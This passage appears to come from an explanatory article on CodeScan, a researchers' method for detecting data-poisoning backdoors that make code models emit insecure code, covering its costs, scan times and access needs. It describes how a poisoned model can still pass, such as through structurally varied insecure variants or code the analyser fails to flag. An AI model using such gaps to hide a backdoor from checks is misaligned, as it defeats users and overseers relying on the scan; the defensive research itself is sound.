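The scan can also miss a target that it does cover. One model had learned three differently structured insecure versions of the same operation, and CodeScan found two. A poisoned model also passes if the analyser doesn't recognise the recurring code as insecure. When the researchers made code that GPT-5 failed to recognise as vulnerable, they had no automatic analyser good enough to judge it and had to inspect the recovered code themselves. But using less poison didn't help the attacker much, because CodeScan recovered the insecure code even from models in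 which the attack seldom worked.

In the cases that Yan and colleagues costed, the analyser's fees averaged less than two cents per scan, compared with up to $2.68 for the analyser on its own. Nearly all the expense comes from running the suspect model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about the size of Code Llama's, a full pass requires 640,000 short completions for each weakness.

The 58-minute average is also too low for planning, because it comes from poisoned models, where the scan stops as soon as it finds something. On a clean model, the scan keeps running until it reaches the time limit. The researchers set that limit at six hours and counted a model as clean if nothing had turned up by then, so checking a clean model for 25 weaknesses could take 150 hours. A shorter limit risks missing backdoors. In a model with all three, CodeScan found the first in about three minutes and the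 last after nearly five and a half hours.

The tester doesn't need the model's weights, but must be able to choose the first token of the model's answer. This is easy with a downloaded model or a code-completion service. A service that accepts only chat messages may not allow it, in which case the tester can use only matched prompts.
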